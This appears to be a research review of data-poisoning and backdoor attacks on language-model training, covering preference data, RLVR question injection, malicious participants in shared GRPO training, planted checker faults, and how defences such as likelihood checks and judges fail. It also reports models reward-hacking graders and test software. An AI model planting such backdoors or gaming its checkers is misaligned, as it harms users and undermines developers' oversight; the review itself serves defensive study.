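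The percentage of poisoned comparisons should matter more for an attack without a trigger, where ten times as many honest comparisons about harm would presumably require about ten times as many flipped labels. For backdoors planted through preference data, the main evidence comes from Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues. They all used the same 42,500 comparisons, so their thresholds of 0.5%, 2% and 5% could equally well be fixed counts of about 210, 850 and 2,100. If the thresholds are fixed counts, an attacker targeting a company with ten million comparisons would need to poison less than 1/200 as many as the percentages imply.

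## Can training on automatically checked answers be poisoned?

Attacks on human feedback corrupt people's judgements of answers. RLVR doesn't use these judgements, because a program sets the reward. In an appendix, Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO with such rewards is "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data because it uses no outside preference labels, though they ran no experiments with GRPO. But *Backdoors in RLVR*, published two months earlier, describes a backdoor planted during GRPO training without altering the checker.

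These claims don't conflict, because they concern different access points. RLVR uses no preference labels, but its questions and stored answers often come from a public dataset. The robustness comes from the rule-based reward, not from GRPO, which only requires a number for each output. If a reward model trained on human comparisons supplied that number, poisoned comparisons could affect the policy much as they do with PPO. Sanderson and colleagues also assume that one trusted party runs the training, which excludes training shared between strangers.

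### Added questions and an honest checker

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attacker can add items to the training set, each with a prompt and a stored answer, but can't change the checker, the other items or the model's outputs. They also don't know which model the developer will train. Their goal is a backdoor that makes the trained model comply with harmful requests.

An honest checker can reward such behaviour because it tests only the final answer. The attack also stays within the sampling limit. The researchers found that safety-trained models sometimes comply with harmful requests if sampled often enough, so training has compliant outputs to reinforce.

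They added 200 items to sets of about 8,000 maths problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions, for poison rates between 1.5% and 2.4%. GRPO sampled eight outputs per prompt and went through the data five times, so the 200 items produced 8,000 outputs to learn from. These are the success rates with the trigger on the maths task:

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After training on the 200 items alone | After training on the mixture |
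|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 74.0% | 75.7% |

Results on the other two tasks were similar. In a separate test on a sixth model, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, poisoning raised the attack's success rate on the maths task from 22.5% to 84.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy was 65.0% after poisoned training and 64.7% after clean training, and its safety score without the trigger barely changed. Four existing defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average.

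However, the researchers overstate the effect in their abstract, where they report that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%. Across all 15 combinations of model and task, the success rate with the trigger averaged 69.0% after poisoned training and 15.3% after clean training, a rise of about 54 percentage points. The 73% is closer to the success rate after poisoned training than to the rise.

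The researchers also counted an attack as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 67.1% success rate over eight attempts would mean about 13% per attempt. Prompts differ in vulnerability, so the true average is higher. The researchers also report that Qwen2.5-7B's mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which may be nearer the rate a user would see.

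Their claim that 200 items are enough "regardless of the dataset size" goes well beyond the main results. The largest training set was only about 1.6 times the size of the smallest, and each size was used for a different task. They also found similar success when they mixed the data in other proportions but kept the number of poisoned items the same. The strongest support in the table is that adding 8,000 clean maths problems to the 200 poisoned items didn't weaken the attack. But maths problems don't teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so they do little to counteract the poison. A developer who also rewarded refusals during this stage might see a different result. Nobody has tested the attack on a set as large as *DeepSeekMath*'s 144,000 questions, where 200 items would be 0.14%.

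The researchers compared the attack with poisoned fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B, using only poisoned data. Fine-tuning needed about 50 examples to match 200 RLVR items (67.4% and 68.9%). But even with 200 examples, the fine-tuned backdoor worked on only 38.9% of harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in its training, compared with 81.9% for RLVR. They conclude that fine-tuning memorises particular answers, while reinforcement learning strengthens a general tendency. However, the fine-tuning attack used a single word as its trigger, while the RLVR attack used a long passage that raised even an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on one benchmark from 2% to 18%. Part of RLVR's advantage could therefore come from the passage. The researchers acknowledge that the passage's length also makes the trigger easier to detect.

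### Outputs from untrusted participants

The attacker has far more control in the shared training that Blagoev and colleagues studied, because it writes some of the outputs that everyone learns from. It hides something malicious in a correct answer, which still earns full reward.

The checker returns one number for the whole output, so there is only one advantage to apply. Leaving out an adjustment for length, output $i$ pushes the parameters in the direction

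$$A_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. Every token has the same $A_i$. The malicious tokens may even get the strongest push, since a step raises a token's score in proportion to $1-p$. With an advantage of 1.73, a routine token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 gets a push of about 0.17, while an inserted token with a probability of 0.001 gets about 1.73.

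In the main tests, four participants, one of them malicious, each trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. In every round, they shared 12 answers to each of 32 questions. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each attack five times and tried two defences, a likelihood check and a judge.

| What the attacker taught | Effect on the honest models | With the likelihood check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
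| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | in almost all outputs within 40 rounds | stopped | stopped |
| A false sum | in about 90% of relevant outputs | not stopped | spread until about round 50, then faded |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | in over 50% of outputs | stopped | stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | not stopped | not stopped |

This is a large budget for text poisoning. A quarter of the answers is 96 per round, so the fixed phrase took up to 3,840 poisoned answers to spread fully. The phrase had no trigger, and anyone who read the outputs would have noticed it. The false sum was closer to a backdoor because it appeared only when a question called for that calculation.

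Blagoev and colleagues argue that the attacker's share of the answers matters, not the number of participants. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers in a group are poisoned and correct, and all the others fail. Each poisoned answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, so their combined push is proportional to

$$f\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

The push is largest, at 0.5, when half the group is poisoned, and falls to 0.43 when a quarter is poisoned and 0.22 when 5% is. It also weakens as the honest models improve, because more of their answers succeed. Accordingly, most of the attacks took longer to work on models with 3 billion parameters.

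The attack's success also depends on how participants divide the work. It failed at very low attacker shares when all participants answered the same questions. Lowering the attacker's share made little difference when each participant supplied every answer to its own questions, because no honest answers diluted the poisoned ones within a group. Hiding the stored answers from participants didn't help either, because an attacker can sample several answers from the model and treat the most common one as probably correct. In two tests, this worked about as well as knowing the answer.

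In the likelihood check, each participant tests whether every token in a received answer is among the 50 most likely under its own model. This takes little compute, but everyone must have the same model. It can't catch the long answers, because the model wrote them itself, or the false sum, because a wrong digit is likely enough to pass. The judge is a separate 14-billion-parameter model that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds anything wrong or irrelevant.

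The judge accepted only 1.5% of the answers with a false sum and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted nearly all the honest solutions but also accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the maths and overlook irrelevant additions. Neither defence was tested against an attacker trying to evade it.

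### Wrong rewards without an attacker

Checkers that nobody has tampered with also make mistakes, and training often works despite many such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often because of formatting. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Language models used as checkers more often accept wrong answers. One had a false positive rate of 33.6% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

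Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If errors depend on nothing else, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the checker flips 40% of its verdicts at random, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so the difference, $J$, is 0.2. The learning signal is weaker but still favours right answers. At 50%, $J$ is zero and the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Above 50%, training favours wrong answers.

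Some experiments come close to this prediction. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4. The pattern of flips matters too. According to their review, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

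Developers can also correct for random errors if they know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed two corrections, one of which raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in one test. Gupta and Joshi note that this correction failed when the stored answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates.

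That failure matters for attacks on the answer key because an attacker would probably choose mistakes the model already makes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this kind of error without an attacker, replacing randomly chosen stored answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With 30% of the answers wrong, most models performed about as well as with clean data. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers on maths and science, but Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, wrong answers of this kind lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

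Training can raise a model's score even when the rewards have nothing to do with the answer. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on update size amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

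Because random rewards contain no information about correctness, these gains show that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence of sound rewards, not that training is good at extracting the truth from bad ones. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so this problem could affect much of the evidence on tolerance of bad rewards.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

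Training that tolerates random errors may still be vulnerable to an attacker. An attacker would make the errors depend on something the model controls, so the model could learn to cause them, which it can't do when errors are random.

Suppose a checker accepts any output with a certain feature, and 1% of the model's outputs have it at first. The checker's error rate then starts at no more than 1%, far below the 40% that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated, but it rises during training. On questions that the model answers correctly 20% of the time, an output with the feature gets a reward of 1, while one without it gets 0.2 on average, so training makes the feature more common. On questions that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, the advantage is only 0.05, so this attack should work best on questions that the model rarely answers correctly.

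In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a perfect checker for sums with several decimal numbers, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO. Random errors mostly just slowed training, even at rates of 50%. A fault that rejected correct answers in a common format also mostly just slowed training, because the models learned to avoid that format.

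Faults that accepted wrong answers were much worse. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. In another test, the checker accepted any output containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% with a correct checker to 64.3% when the word was a polite opening and to 0.6% when it was associated with programming. The models had learned the habits that went with each word, so they still did the arithmetic after the polite opening, but with the programming word they wrote code and invented its output.

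The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. Accepting them on both sides only hindered training, even though the error rate was strictly higher. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that two repairs to a checker could remove the same number of errors but produce models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. A developer who measures only how often a checker is wrong could therefore miss a harmful planted fault.

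Not every planted fault works. In the review's account of the sum experiments, the models didn't exploit a fault that fired only half the time, because it gave them too small an advantage. In another study, researchers built eight biases into language models that acted as judges, and the models in training exploited only six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. In a further study, programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions raised the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems.

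An attacker could be more likely to succeed by poisoning an earlier stage of training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from examples of reasoning, 1.2% of which exploited the test software instead of solving the problem. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to exploit the software within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned the exploit, but their performance only stalled. The comparison is weak because it involves so few models, but it is consistent with poisoned fine-tuning making a rare behaviour common enough for rewards to reinforce.

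The faults in the sum experiments applied to every question, so the damage was obvious to anyone who knew the right answers. A backdoor would be harder to notice. If the fault applied only to questions containing a trigger, and 0.1% of questions contained it, at most about 0.1% of rewards would be wrong, even after the model had fully learned the behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* establishes limits on what a developer can detect or identify from a checker's feedback alone, so the rewards may not be enough to find the fault.

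### Which access points researchers have tested

Researchers have tested targeted attacks through only some of the routes an attacker could use to poison reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Evidence about the other routes comes from accidental errors or from faults that researchers planted to study training.

| Access point | Attack with a chosen target | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
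| Added questions | tested on six models | none needed |
| Other participants' outputs | tested on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | none needed |
| Stored answers | none in these studies | training with random or typical wrong answers |
| Test suites | none in these studies | audits, and training with accidentally weak tests |
| Checker or judge | planted faults, but no backdoor | exploits that models found during training |
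| Third-party environments for agents | proposed only | audits |

Test suites look easy to poison. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs. If tests written in good faith leave gaps this often, a deliberate gap would be hard to tell from a mistake. But the audit didn't involve training a model on those tests, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

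There is even less evidence about poisoning the environments used to train agents. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a set of software tools, with a program that grades the agent's work. In one audit, 13 frontier models exploited flaws in the grading programs in between 0% and 22.3% of cases, and repairs reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in such graders affect training. *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* planted backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents through simulators, but did not target language models. A company that sold environments would control the prompts, the tests and the grader, so it could combine methods that researchers have so far tested separately.
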